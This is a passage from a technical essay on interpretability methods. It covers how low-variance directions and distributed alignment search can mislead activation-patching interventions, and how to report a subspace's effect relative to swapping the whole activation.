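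Salfati explains the result by defining importance as variance times sensitivity, but also reports that sensitivity to small noise is nearly equal in all 768 directions. Importance would then be about as concentrated as variance, which is inconsistent with the perplexities. Sensitivity to small noise, averaged over tokens, may be too crude a measure of what the model uses. In a comparison in Mistral 7B that doesn't depend on this measure, the 128 directions in a middle layer that best predicted the last layer overlapped by only 4% with the 128 leading principal components, compared with about 3% expected for random subspaces of that size.

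### When an intervention misleads

Directions with little variance can also make an intervention look more successful than it should. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a disconnected direction d, which differs between two prompts but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction e, which could change the output but is the same for both prompts. Suppose the prompts differ by Δ along d, and a researcher swaps their activations along

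v = (d + e)/√2.

The activation then moves by Δ/2 along d and by Δ/2 along e. The movement along e changes the output, although the model wasn't using e to tell the prompts apart. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model, in a layer that contributes very little to the task they studied.

Principal components are less prone to this error because a direction along which activations hardly vary gets a small eigenvalue, and the leading components are nearly orthogonal to it. The risk is greater for methods that train a subspace to change the output, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which Feucht and colleagues used to find their addition subspaces.

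Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured the size of the problem. On a movie-review task in six small models, one direction trained by DAS at the last step before the output changed the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as much as replacing the entire activation. To first order, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole:

g·Δ = g·PPᵀΔ + g·(I − PPᵀ)Δ,

where Δ is now the full difference between the two activations. A part can exceed the whole only if the remaining directions push the output back. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole activation, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess. Researchers should therefore report a subspace's effect as a share of the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place, and treat a share well above 100% as a warning.

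Interventions can also underestimate a subspace. If the model keeps a second copy of the information elsewhere, ablating the first may change nothing.

In principle, a researcher could choose k by intervention, taking the smallest number of directions that reproduces the effect of the whole activation on held-out prompts. Feucht and colleagues tried every dimension up to 8 for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and addition. The largest dimension they tried usually gave the best result, so the sweep doesn't establish how many directions the model needs.
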